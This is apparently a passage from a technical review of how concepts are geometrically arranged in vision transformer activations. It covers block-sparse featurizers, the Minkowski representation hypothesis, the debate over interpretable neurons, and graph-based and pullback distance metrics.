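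SMixAE, which Francel designed in 2026 to find manifolds in language models, is closer to a BSF. It encodes an activation into groups called experts, compresses each expert to a few coordinates and keeps the experts with the largest norms. Unlike a BSF, it applies a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values, before compressing. It also selects experts across a whole batch, so one activation can have more active experts than another.

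### Recovery of known manifolds

Fel and colleagues compared these methods on synthetic 128-dimensional activations. They built 128 concepts, half of them line segments and half drawn from the seven curved or flat shapes in Bhalla and colleagues' benchmark. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen concepts, without noise. The concepts have about 237 embedding dimensions in total, so they have to share dimensions, unlike the 48 manifolds in that benchmark.

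For each concept, the researchers found the block whose firing best predicted when the concept was present, and measured how much of the concept's true contribution that block reconstructed. They let the SAE use as many atoms for each concept as the concept had embedding dimensions.

| Method | Mean R² per concept | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with the true subspaces given | 0.99 | – |
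| Block-sparse featurizers (three versions) | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

To repair SMixAE, Fel and colleagues removed the leaky ReLU and selected experts separately for each activation. For the MFA, they kept the learned subspaces but replaced the weighted average with a sum, choosing the few subspaces that best fit each activation and fitting them jointly by least squares. The increase from 0.38 to 0.88 suggests that the mixture had found useful subspaces but lost most of the information by averaging over them. Fel and colleagues call the MFA repair a heuristic because it abandons the model's underlying assumption.

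The benchmark favours BSFs because its activations follow the additive mixture of manifolds that BSFs assume. If each activation had come from one region, the MFA would have been the matching model. The scores show that BSFs can recover an additive mixture where one exists, but not whether one exists in DINOv3.

### Concepts that still split

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) obtained lower scores on similar data in an independent follow-up, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. Part of the gap may be because they used one fixed setting, while Fel and colleagues reported the best of a sweep. Their Grassmannian BSFs, with 256 blocks of size 3 and four blocks active at a time, had a mean recovery of 0.77. An SAE of the same size scored 0.36, or up to 0.65 after they grouped its atoms by firing statistics. When they made some concepts tend to occur together, the best grouped SAE fell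 to 0.59 and the BSF stayed at 0.77. Blocks therefore have a clear advantage over regrouping when concepts are correlated, as they presumably are in photographs.

In many of the failures, a concept had split across exactly two blocks. The two blocks covered nearly perpendicular parts of the manifold's subspace, so each captured a different projection of the whole shape, whereas an SAE's tiles cover different stretches of the manifold. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent this, and with eight active blocks instead of four, every concept split. Yet each concept ended up in a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so none of the shapes was impossible to capture.

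Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. The two blocks in a pair began to specialise in the concept at about the same time. Their subspaces at first overlapped about twice as much as random subspaces, then moved apart. The researchers don't fully understand why, but they suspect that each block receives training signal only from the samples on which it fires, which reinforces its differences from the other.

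Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, stops two blocks with overlapping subspaces from being active on the same activation, so each has to learn to reconstruct the whole concept. If the overlap keeps growing, the block that has won more often takes over permanently. On the correlated data, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 77% to 90%.

Splitting also occurs in real vision models. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and CLIP and found that most features were split among several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect of removing a feature.

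*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) uses labelled objects to address the problem. The method initializes some blocks of a vanilla BSF with the strongest directions among DINOv3 patches that show a given kind of object. It then adds training terms that reward a block for responding to that object and for reconstructing how the object differs from its surroundings. Language-model judges examined the image regions where each block responded most strongly and found a specific shared meaning in 93% of the pairs they compared, against 68% for a BSF with the same object losses but without the labelled starting directions or adaptive loss weighting.

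GGF also did better on object categories left out of the guidance. Using one block per category, it detected 66% of the image crops containing the object, compared with 59% for the other BSF, with a false-positive rate of about 5% for both. This makes its blocks more useful for finding objects, but people supplied the labels, so a single block that captures "baseball glove" is weaker evidence that DINOv3 itself represents baseball gloves as one concept.

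### Choosing the block size

R² can't settle how large blocks should be, because it rises whenever they grow. Fel and colleagues use description length instead, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy:

$$L(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(z) + L(r) + \tfrac{1}{N}L(D).$$

The first term is the code length needed to specify which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active. The others are the code lengths of the coordinates $z$, the residual $r = x - zD$, and the dictionary, whose code length is divided across $N$ tokens.

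Blocks make the first term much cheaper for a given number of atoms. With 1,000 blocks of three atoms, of which eight are active, it comes to

$$\log_2\binom{1000}{8} \approx 64 \text{ bits}.$$

An SAE with the same 3,000 atoms and the same 24 active coefficients has to specify each active atom separately, which takes $\log_2\binom{3000}{24} \approx 198$ bits. The extra 134 bits allow the SAE to combine any 24 atoms, which should leave a smaller residual.

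Encoding the coordinates and the residual takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \sigma^2/\delta)$ bits for each axis with variance $\sigma^2$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated error. An axis with variance $3\delta$ therefore takes one bit. Larger blocks have more coordinates to encode but leave a smaller residual, so the total number of bits can be lowest at an intermediate block size.

The result depends on $\delta$, which Fel and colleagues set by experiment. They rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured how well linear probes performed. Classification and segmentation performance barely dropped until R² fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. The main results therefore allow an error of 20% of the variance.

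Fel and colleagues then trained 288 featurizers on DINOv3's final layer, with blocks of 1 to 32 atoms. For the Grassmannian version, descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four atoms, and the best size fell slightly as the number of blocks grew. The vanilla version did best with one to three, so in some settings single directions worked as well as larger blocks. The group-lasso version tolerated the largest blocks. They describe the minima as shallow and treat only the direction of the effect as reliable.

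The comparison with SAEs is also less strict than the support calculation suggests. Fel and colleagues varied the block size but kept the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed. A featurizer with 4,096 three-atom blocks, eight of them active, is therefore compared with an SAE that has 4,096 atoms and eight active coefficients. The first term is the same for both, so the blocks can do better only by leaving a smaller residual, and they have three times as many atoms to do it with. An SAE with 12,288 atoms and 24 active coefficients would be a better match.

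### How many dimensions DINOv3's concepts use

The best block size is a compromise across the whole dictionary, and an individual block may not use all its dimensions. To find out how many each block uses, Fel and colleagues calculated the stable rank of its codes, which is their total variance divided by their variance along the strongest axis. The stable rank ranges from 1, when the codes lie along a line, to $b$, when they spread evenly across all $b$ dimensions.

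On DINOv3, the mean stable rank levelled off near 3, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. Fel and colleagues report in their plain-language account that blocks of 16 rarely exceeded 4. They conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions, but do not consider this a final answer.

The effective rank was very different, at around 10 out of 16 for the vanilla and Grassmannian versions and just under 3 for the group-lasso version. The two measures are compatible. For example, a block with a third of its variance along one axis and the rest spread evenly over the other 15 has a stable rank of 3 and an effective rank of about 11.5. So the figure of three reflects how strongly the leading axis dominates. The weaker axes could be finer variation within the concept, fragments of other concepts or noise, and neither measure can distinguish between these.

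Both measures count embedding dimensions, so an evenly populated ring scores 2. They are also computed on blocks, which need not correspond to concepts. A concept split across two blocks appears to have fewer dimensions than it does, and one that shares a block with unrelated concepts appears to have more. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic data, one block accounted for as many as three separate one-dimensional features. The noise baseline that would help with SAE dictionaries would also help here. If blocks trained on matching Gaussian noise also had a stable rank near 3, that rank would be little evidence about concepts.

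Giving every block the same size encourages both errors, but mixing sizes has proved difficult. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried blocks of one, two and three dimensions together. Larger blocks tended to have larger norms and were selected even for simple line segments. When they corrected for size, the one-dimensional blocks were selected too often. None of the four selection rules they tried worked, although a featurizer that assigned concepts to blocks of the right size would have had a lower training loss. Once a concept was assigned to a block early in training, gradient descent could not move it to another.

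Dalili and Mahdavi use a training penalty to set the number of dimensions for each concept. Their featurizer, SASA, also selects groups of directions by norm. The penalty applies to the sum of the singular values within each group, which pushes weakly used dimensions towards zero. In the language model Mistral 7B, one group contained all twelve months as a complete ring in calendar order. On GPT-2, using a small number of coordinates, SASA's groups predicted the members of concept families more accurately than an SAE of matched size, but reconstruction was worse. Nobody has yet reported whether the penalty would give different numbers of dimensions for different DINOv3 concepts.

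### What a block leaves undetermined

Training fixes a block's coordinates only up to rotation. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains that rotating or reflecting a block's code, with a matching change to its encoder and atoms, leaves the subspace, the reconstruction and the norm unchanged. Two training runs could therefore find the same plane for line orientation but assign different coordinates to a vertical line. The loadings of an MFA have the same ambiguity.

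Rotation leaves distances, angles and loops within the block unchanged, so the shape of the cloud is still meaningful, but the individual coordinates have no meaning of their own. PCA gives a standard set of axes when the variances differ. On an evenly populated circle the variances are equal, so the principal axes are as arbitrary as the ones the featurizer learned.

The objective also does not directly constrain the relative orientation of blocks. The reconstruction error depends only on the sum of the contributions, and the Grassmannian version requires atoms to be perpendicular only within a block. Researchers can measure the principal angles between two blocks after training, but these angles need the same null baselines and comparisons between runs as the angles between SAE atoms.

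These angles can be misleading when a concept is split between blocks. Two blocks that each hold half of a helix's subspace end up nearly perpendicular, as do two blocks for unrelated concepts. Checking which blocks fire together helps only a little, because the limit on active blocks makes the two halves less likely to fire at the same time. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic data, the halves fired together more often than expected by chance, but not very often.

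## How the parts combine into one activation

Block-sparse featurizers assume that the parts of an activation add together, while mixtures of factor analyzers assume that each activation comes from a single region. Both methods produce a result even if their assumption is false, so we need separate evidence of how the parts combine.

### The Minkowski representation hypothesis

Fel, Wang and colleagues propose that each activation in a vision transformer is a sum of weighted averages, one for each of several groups of archetypes. Archetypes are points in the feature space that serve as extreme examples, such as a typical rabbit or a pure brown. For example, a token might be mostly rabbit in the animal group, brown in the colour group and fluffy in the texture group.

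Formally, divide a layer's archetypes into $m$ groups. Each group $i$ has a convex hull $\mathcal{P}_i$, the set of all weighted averages of its archetypes, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For three archetypes, the hull is a filled triangle. The Minkowski representation hypothesis makes two claims about the set $\mathcal{X}$ of the layer's activations:

1. The set is a Minkowski sum of the hulls: $\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{P}_1 \oplus \dots \oplus \mathcal{P}_m$.
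2. Each activation uses only a few groups: $x = \sum_{i \in S} p_i$, where $p_i$ is a point in $\mathcal{P}_i$ and $S$ is a small set of groups.

As written, the first claim describes a sum over all the groups, and the second describes a sum over only a few. Fel, Wang and colleagues reconcile them by letting different inputs select different groups, so the full set is a union of smaller sums. This union need not be convex, even though each Minkowski sum of convex sets is.

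Under the convex-hull hypothesis, an activation can become no more rabbit-like than the rabbit archetype, so steering should help up to that point and then fail. The linear representation hypothesis sets no limit on how far a concept can grow along its direction. The convex-hull hypothesis is also narrower than the additive mixture of manifolds, which allows a hollow ring, because a convex hull would include the ring's interior.

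The idea that tokens are mixtures of prototypes comes partly from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory that concepts are convex regions, so if two shades are both brown, every shade between them is too. It also comes from DINOv2's training, which scores tokens against large sets of prototypes. But the tokens pass through a small nonlinear network before the scoring, so even if training favours mixtures of prototypes in that network's output, the tokens themselves need not be mixtures. The model's architecture provides a better argument for the idea.

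### What attention contributes

A transformer's attention heads move information between tokens. Each token has a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update a token, a head does the following:

1. It takes the inner product of the token's query with every token's key, which gives one score per token.
2. It applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to 1.
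3. It outputs the weighted average of the value vectors, $y = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$.

The output therefore lies in the convex hull of the values. With values $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ and weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, for example, it is $(1,1)$, and no choice of weights could put it outside that triangle. Each head's output then passes through a matrix $W_h$, which moves the corners of the hull but leaves the weights unchanged. Finally, the layer adds up the heads. If $V_h$ is the set of values for head $h$, the result lies in

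$$W_1\,\mathrm{conv}(V_1) \oplus \dots \oplus W_H\,\mathrm{conv}(V_H),$$

which is a Minkowski sum with one convex piece per head.

The derivation is correct, but it proves less than the hypothesis requires. The corners are the value vectors of one image's tokens, so they change from image to image, while the hypothesis requires one set of archetypes for the whole layer. The hull of all value vectors from all images would supply one, but any bounded set of points fits inside some polytope, so we would learn almost nothing about shape from it.

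The derivation also doesn't show that the outputs fill the sum. Fel, Wang and colleagues prove that the outputs fill it if a query can produce every possible pattern of scores. That condition fails in the version of DINOv2 they studied, which has 261 tokens per image but only 64 numbers per query in each head. The possible score patterns therefore span at most 64 of the 261 dimensions, or 65 counting a constant shift that softmax ignores. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the outputs might still fill the sum.

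The combination is also not sparse. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so every head contributes to every token unless its weighted average happens to be close to zero, for instance because it attends to tokens with small value vectors.

### Residual connections and feedforward layers

A transformer layer adds its attention output to the incoming token instead of replacing it. This is the residual connection, and the running total is the residual stream. The layer then adds the output of a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. After $L$ layers, a token is

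$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (\text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell),$$

where $x_0$ is the initial patch vector, including its position.

Residual connections thus support the claim that each activation is a sum. A Minkowski sum also requires that every combination of parts can occur. In the earlier example of colour and shape, the activations fill a square only if the two vary freely. If shape always matches colour, the activations lie on the diagonal, although each is still a colour part plus a shape part. In a transformer, each head computes its attention weights from tokens that earlier layers produced, so the parts depend on one another.

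Feedforward layers are harder to describe in terms of archetypes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that in language models, each feedforward neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. DINOv2's feedforward neurons do the same. Their activations need not sum to 1, so the result is a weighted sum of directions rather than an average of points, which is closer to the linear representation hypothesis than to archetypes.

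These layers can also bend a straight set. Suppose tokens lie on a line segment, at positions $t$ from −1 to 1, and one neuron adds $\max(0, t)$ in a perpendicular direction. The new tokens lie at $(t, \max(0,t))$, on a line with a kink at the origin. The midpoint of its ends, $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, is $(0, 0.5)$, which is not on the line, so the set is no longer convex.

LayerNorm, which rescales each token to a standard mean and variance, has a similar effect. Fel, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it preserves convex combinations only while the mean and variance stay fixed, and in practice they differ from token to token. LayerNorm puts every 768-dimensional token essentially on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, then applies a learned scaling and shift. The midpoint of two points on a sphere lies inside it, and the same is true of the ellipsoid that the learned scaling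 produces. Tokens read after the model's last LayerNorm therefore cannot form a convex solid. The hypothesis can at best hold approximately there, and how closely it holds has to be measured.

### The evidence from DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues report three results on tokens from DINOv2's last layer, and describe them as "compatible evidence, not proof".

The first piece of evidence is a comparison between the straight line joining two tokens and the shortest path through a graph that links each token to its nearest neighbours. The straight line soon moved away from the data, while the graph path stayed close. But a graph path is built from short steps between data points, so it would stay close in almost any dataset. The straight line's behaviour is also weak evidence, because samples in hundreds of dimensions are sparse. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length each have a cosine of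 only 0.71 with their midpoint, and often no other sample is closer to the midpoint, even when the samples come from a featureless ball.

If $x$ and $y$ belong to a Minkowski sum of convex sets, so does their midpoint, because their parts can be averaged within each set. Taken literally, the first claim of the hypothesis therefore predicts that straight lines between points stay inside the space. The union of smaller sums or sparse sampling could explain why lines leave it, but then the result is no longer evidence for a Minkowski sum over other curved or broken shapes. Repeating the measurement on Gaussian noise with the same covariance would at least show how much of the gap needs explaining.

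The second result uses archetypal analysis, a method that Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman published in 1994. Given a matrix $X$ with one token per row, it minimises

$$\|X - ABX\|^2,$$

where the rows of $A$ and $B$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The rows of $BX$ are the archetypes, each a weighted average of real tokens, and $A$ rebuilds every token as a weighted average of archetypes. This is the hypothesis with a single group. With as few as ten archetypes per image, it had a lower error than an SAE, despite its stricter constraints.

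The comparison favors archetypal analysis, which fits its ten points to the same image it reconstructs, while an SAE uses one dictionary for every image. Ten archetypes for each of the 1.4 million images used to train the DINOv2 dictionary would total 14 million. It would be fairer to fit archetypes on some images and test how well they reconstruct others.

A better baseline is PCA on the same image. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, so their reconstruction error can't be lower than that of nine principal components. Fel, Wang and colleagues also found that a few principal components account for most of the variance among one image's tokens, so much of the archetypes' success may come from low dimension alone. A small gap between the archetypes' error and the PCA error would be evidence for convexity, because a round nine-dimensional cloud would fit poorly inside a ten-cornered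 solid.

Even a small gap would not show that parts add, because a Minkowski sum of polytopes is itself a polytope, which a single group with enough corners can describe. Three triangles in separate planes need nine archetypes as three groups, but a single group needs 27 to describe their sum, one for each of its $3 \times 3 \times 3$ corners. If ten archetypes are enough for an image, either few groups vary within it or the sum contributes little.

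The third result is that, after clustering, the matrix showing which archetypes tokens use together had bright blocks along its diagonal. Fel, Wang and colleagues interpret these blocks as the groups in the hypothesis. Sorting a matrix by cluster tends to produce such blocks even from noise, so a shuffled matrix should go through the same procedure for comparison. Separate regions would also produce blocks. If an image's tokens form one clump for a rabbit and another for grass, rabbit tokens will mix rabbit archetypes and grass tokens will mix grass archetypes, even if no parts are added together. Independent parts that add would look different in a single-group fit, because each corner would already combine them, as each of the square's four corners combines a colour and a shape. The blocks therefore fit a mixture at least as well as a sum. The SAE's codes for the same model showed no blocks.

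Testing the predictions that Fel, Wang and colleagues leave to future work may be more useful. If the hypothesis holds for the reason they give, the blocks should correspond to individual attention heads, and the subspaces of different heads should add.

### Why a sum cannot be uniquely undone

Even if the hypothesis is exactly true, the activations may not reveal the parts. A regular hexagon with sides of length 1 shows why.

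Three segments of length 1 are centred on the origin and point at 0°, 60° and 120°. Adding one point from each, in every possible way, fills a regular hexagon. Adding points in the same way from an equilateral triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and an upside-down copy with corners at $(0,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ fills the same hexagon in the same place.

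One researcher could report three concepts with one dimension each, and another two concepts with two dimensions each. Both would be exactly right about which activations are possible, but they would disagree about how many concepts there are, how many dimensions each has and what its archetypes represent.

Knowing the parts would not determine the codes either. Taking the midpoint of each of the three segments gives the hexagon's centre, but so does moving $t$ from the midpoint along the first, $-t$ along the second and $t$ along the third, for any $t$ up to one half. The position on each segment is unique only for points on the hexagon's boundary.

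Fel, Wang and colleagues prove the general result with support functions. The support function $h_{\mathcal{X}}(u)$ is the furthest that a set $\mathcal{X}$ reaches in the direction $u$, and for a Minkowski sum these distances add:

$$h_{\mathcal{X}}(u) = \sum_i h_{\mathcal{P}_i}(u).$$

The hexagon reaches a distance of 1 towards the corner at 60°. That distance is the sum of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 from the three segments, or of 1 and 0 from the two triangles. Recovering the parts means splitting one function into several, which can usually be done in many ways. The paper's own example is a rectangle, where one side can be split into two shorter parallel segments in infinitely many ways.

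Their proof slightly overstates the freedom, because subtracting one support function from another does not always give a support function. A triangle, for instance, can only be written as a sum of smaller copies of itself. How ambiguous a layer is depends on its shape, so the result is a reason for caution about recovery in general, but it does not prove that recovery is impossible for every layer.

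It also doesn't account for how often each activation occurs. If the points on each part were independent and evenly spread, activations halfway from the hexagon's centre to a corner would be half as dense as at the centre for the segments, but only a quarter as dense for the triangles. Assuming independence would therefore make it possible to tell the two apart. Sparsity also helps, because if sometimes only one part is present, some activations will lie on a single segment or triangle. Block-sparse featurizers probably benefited from this in the synthetic benchmark, where only four of 128 concepts were present at a time.

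SAEs have a similar problem. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that an SAE's features would not be unique even with zero reconstruction error and a fixed level of sparsity, which makes it unclear what the "true" features are.

Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest examining the layer's attention weights and earlier layers as well as its activations. Once the network has run, each head's weights and values are available, so its contribution can be computed exactly. In the hexagon example, finding two heads with three values each would show that the hexagon was built from two triangles. This method recovers the parts the network added, but a head need not correspond to a concept, since one head may carry several concepts and several heads may share one. Each token is also the sum of many parts. In the version of DINOv2 they studied, which has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, a token leaving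 the last layer contains 144 head outputs, not counting the feedforward layers.

### Starting from the network's own neurons

Feedforward neurons are another decomposition that requires no fitting. A nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a layer's neurons would generally change what the network computes, whereas a block's coordinates can be rotated freely. Researchers moved away from neurons because many seemed polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts.

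In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, disputed that view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its own examples. He had helped to find the most influential one, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a famous neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share.

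His main evidence from vision is a retrained InceptionV1. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. After some ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, he judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had a neuron for each kind. Under superposition, the smaller versions should instead have had more neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

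This is good evidence that polysemantic neurons are avoidable, but weaker evidence about existing models, because Cammarata reports that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. He judges from examples that these neurons extend to neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older convolutional network, principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. The two findings are compatible if architecture determines how interpretable neurons are, in which case each network needs to be checked separately.

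The rest of the evidence comes from language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, though he warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

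In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of the neurons distinguished passages where they fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

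A neuron's output may be simpler than the inputs that make it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and about the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

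In the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives a more specific reply. It measured how many neurons 23 language models need per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model had sorted tokens among its experts. The reply has not yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

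### What legible neurons would say about shape

Interpretable neurons would partly explain how the parts combine into one activation. A feedforward layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each scaled by how strongly its neuron fires. But no one could use a sum of 286,000 terms to picture where an activation lies, even if each term were readable, and the sum leaves out what attention adds.

The gap is wider in a transformer than in a convolutional network. In InceptionV1, the neurons of a layer are the axes of its feature space, so interpreting a neuron also interprets one of the space's coordinates. DINOv2's tokens lie in the residual stream, whose axes are not neurons. The version that Fel, Wang and colleagues studied has 3,072 feedforward neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 vectors in a 768-dimensional space. That is 48 vectors per dimension, slightly more than in their SAE's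 dictionary. A token alone therefore does not determine which neurons produced it.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where a model has to fit more into less space, but not in the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons without that making the arrangement of concepts in token space any easier to read.

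Labels also wouldn't reveal the shape of each concept, as the eight edge detectors on a ring showed, so researchers would still need to look at which neurons fire together. That evidence is more trustworthy with neurons than with an SAE's atoms, because neurons stay the same each time researchers repeat the analysis. A pattern in their joint firing therefore comes from the network rather than from a featurizer's training.

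## Measuring distance inside the space

Concept lists show which parts add up to an activation, but the only distances they provide between activations are straight-line and cosine distance. Both ignore where other activations lie and treat every direction as equally important to the network. Researchers can take the other activations into account by measuring distance along a path through the data. They can account for the importance of each direction by measuring how much a move changes the network's output.

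### Shortest paths through the data

On a smooth curve, the straight line between two nearby points is almost as long as the stretch of curve between them. A neighbour graph therefore builds long distances out of short ones:

1. Collect activations from many images and treat each one as a point.
2. Link each point to its neighbours. The radius rule links any two points closer than a chosen distance $\epsilon$, while the k-nearest rule links each point to the $k$ points closest to it.
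3. Give each link a length equal to the straight-line distance between its ends.
4. Find the shortest route along the links, usually with Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outwards from the starting point. The length of this route is the estimated distance.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* (2012) proves that only counting the links in a k-nearest neighbor graph converges to a misleading distance as the number of points grows. Links are shorter where points are denser, so a route through common kinds of image would have more links than an equally long route through rare ones.

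The graph takes fairly little compute to use. *Reranker Optimization via Geodesic Distances on k-NN Manifolds* (2026), which applies the method to search results, reports that finding all distances from one point typically takes about $kM \log M$ steps for $M$ points. With a million tokens and $k = 10$, the graph has at most 10 million links, compared with about 500 billion possible pairs.

The neighbourhood size is difficult to choose. If it is too small, the graph splits into disconnected pieces, and if it is too large, links jump between parts of the data that are far apart along the curve. For example, a C-shaped curve of radius 1 whose ends are 0.3 apart is about 6 long, since a full circle would be about 6.28. Suppose 101 points are spaced evenly along it, about 0.06 apart. If each point links to its five nearest neighbours, every link follows the curve and the estimated distance between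 the ends is about 5.97. With six neighbours, the end points link across the gap, and the estimate drops to 0.3.

That one link changes many distances. Two points that each lie 1 unit from an end, on opposite sides of the gap, are about 4 apart along the curve but 2.3 apart through the shortcut. Uneven sampling makes the shortcut harder to avoid. If 50 points fell at random along the C, the longest empty stretch would typically be about 0.5, so a radius large enough to connect all the points along the curve would often bridge the gap as well.

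Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024), in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, propose a way to remove such links. The neighbours of an ordinary link's two ends are close to each other, while those of a shortcut's two ends can reach each other only through the shortcut. Ollivier-Ricci curvature measures this difference on a scale from −2 to 1, and shortcuts tend to score −1 or less. The method sets aside the low-scoring links, finds the shortest route between each one's ends through the remaining links, and deletes the link only if that route is long. In the C, the route is 20 times as long as the link.

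Saidi and colleagues report better results on synthetic shapes and single-cell gene-expression data. But the test can't distinguish a shortcut from a real connection with few images along it, and it would probably delete both.

Vision transformers are also a problem for nearest-neighbour graphs, because in hundreds of dimensions a token's nearest neighbour can be almost as far away as a random token. The links in the graph are then no longer short. Anyone using such a graph on DINOv2 should compare the length of the links with typical distances between tokens, and check that the distance estimates stabilise as they add images. Even a perfect graph would measure each link in a straight line, so its distances would include variation that has no effect on the rest of the network.

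### Measuring a step by its effect

A pullback metric measures a small step by how much it changes a later output. Let $f$ be the part of the network between the chosen layer and that output. Its Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of rates at which each output number changes with each coordinate of the activation. A small step $v$ changes the output by about $Jv$, so the step has length

$$\|Jv\| = \sqrt{v^\top G v}, \qquad G = J^\top J.$$

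Suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = (3x_1,\ 0.1x_2)$. Then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The point $(1, 0)$ is at distance 3 from the origin, and the point $(0, 5)$ is at distance 0.5. Their Euclidean distances are 1 and 5, which reverses the order.

In this example $J$ is the same everywhere, so a straight line is a shortest path. In a real network $J$ changes from point to point, so the length of a path is the total length of its small steps, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them.

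Whatever the task, pullback distance has the advantage over Euclidean distance that it doesn't change when features are rescaled in a way that leaves the network's outputs the same. Suppose the layer held $2x_2$ instead of $x_2$, and the next layer halved the weight on it. Every output would be the same, but the point $(0, 5)$ would move to $(0, 10)$, doubling its Euclidean distance from the origin, while its pullback distance would still be 0.5. Euclidean distances, and the neighbour graphs that rely on them, therefore depend partly on this choice of scale.

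When the output is a set of probabilities, researchers usually replace $G$ with $J^\top H J$, where $H$ is the Fisher information. Half the squared length of a small step then approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities before and after the step, a standard measure of how much they have changed. *FishBack* (2026) uses this version to calculate how much steering a language model changes its output probabilities, and finds that the change depends strongly on the steering direction.

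The pullback distance between two different points can be zero. If $f$ did not depend on $x_2$, for example, points that differ only in $x_2$ would be at distance zero. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) argues that two activations with the same output should be at distance zero, because they are equivalent for the model's behaviour. But a pullback metric can also put points with the same output at a positive distance. With $f(x) = x^2$, the points −1 and 1 both give the output 1, but every path between them passes through 0, so the output falls from 1 to 0 and rises again, and the distance is 2.

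### What the approximations lose

Finding the shortest path is impractical in a large network, so researchers usually measure the length of the straight line between two points, using $G$ at one or more places along it. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in two small language models in *Prompt Geometry*. They took 200 messages to a bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing a single token. For every pair of versions of the same message, they compared several distances between the inputs with the change in the model's next-token probabilities.

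For Qwen3-0.6B, Euclidean distance had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the actual change. The Fisher pullback reached 0.40 with $G$ from one end of the line, 0.56 with the average of both ends, and 0.84 with six points along the line. For GPT-2, the correlation rose similarly, from 0.15 with Euclidean distance to 0.91 with the Fisher pullback. In GPT-2, the same step also had about four times as large an effect near the middle of the line as at the ends. Points near the middle do not correspond to any real token, so measurements at the ends are a poor guide to the effect of steps between them.

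The high score for the full line is less impressive than it looks, because adding up the effects of the steps gives the length of the route the output takes, which matches the total change if that route is fairly direct. Cavanagh and colleagues point out that adding up the steps also takes more computation than running the model on both inputs and comparing the results. So a pullback metric is mainly useful for studying the space, unless someone can train a substitute that needs less computation.

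### Task-induced metrics for vision transformers

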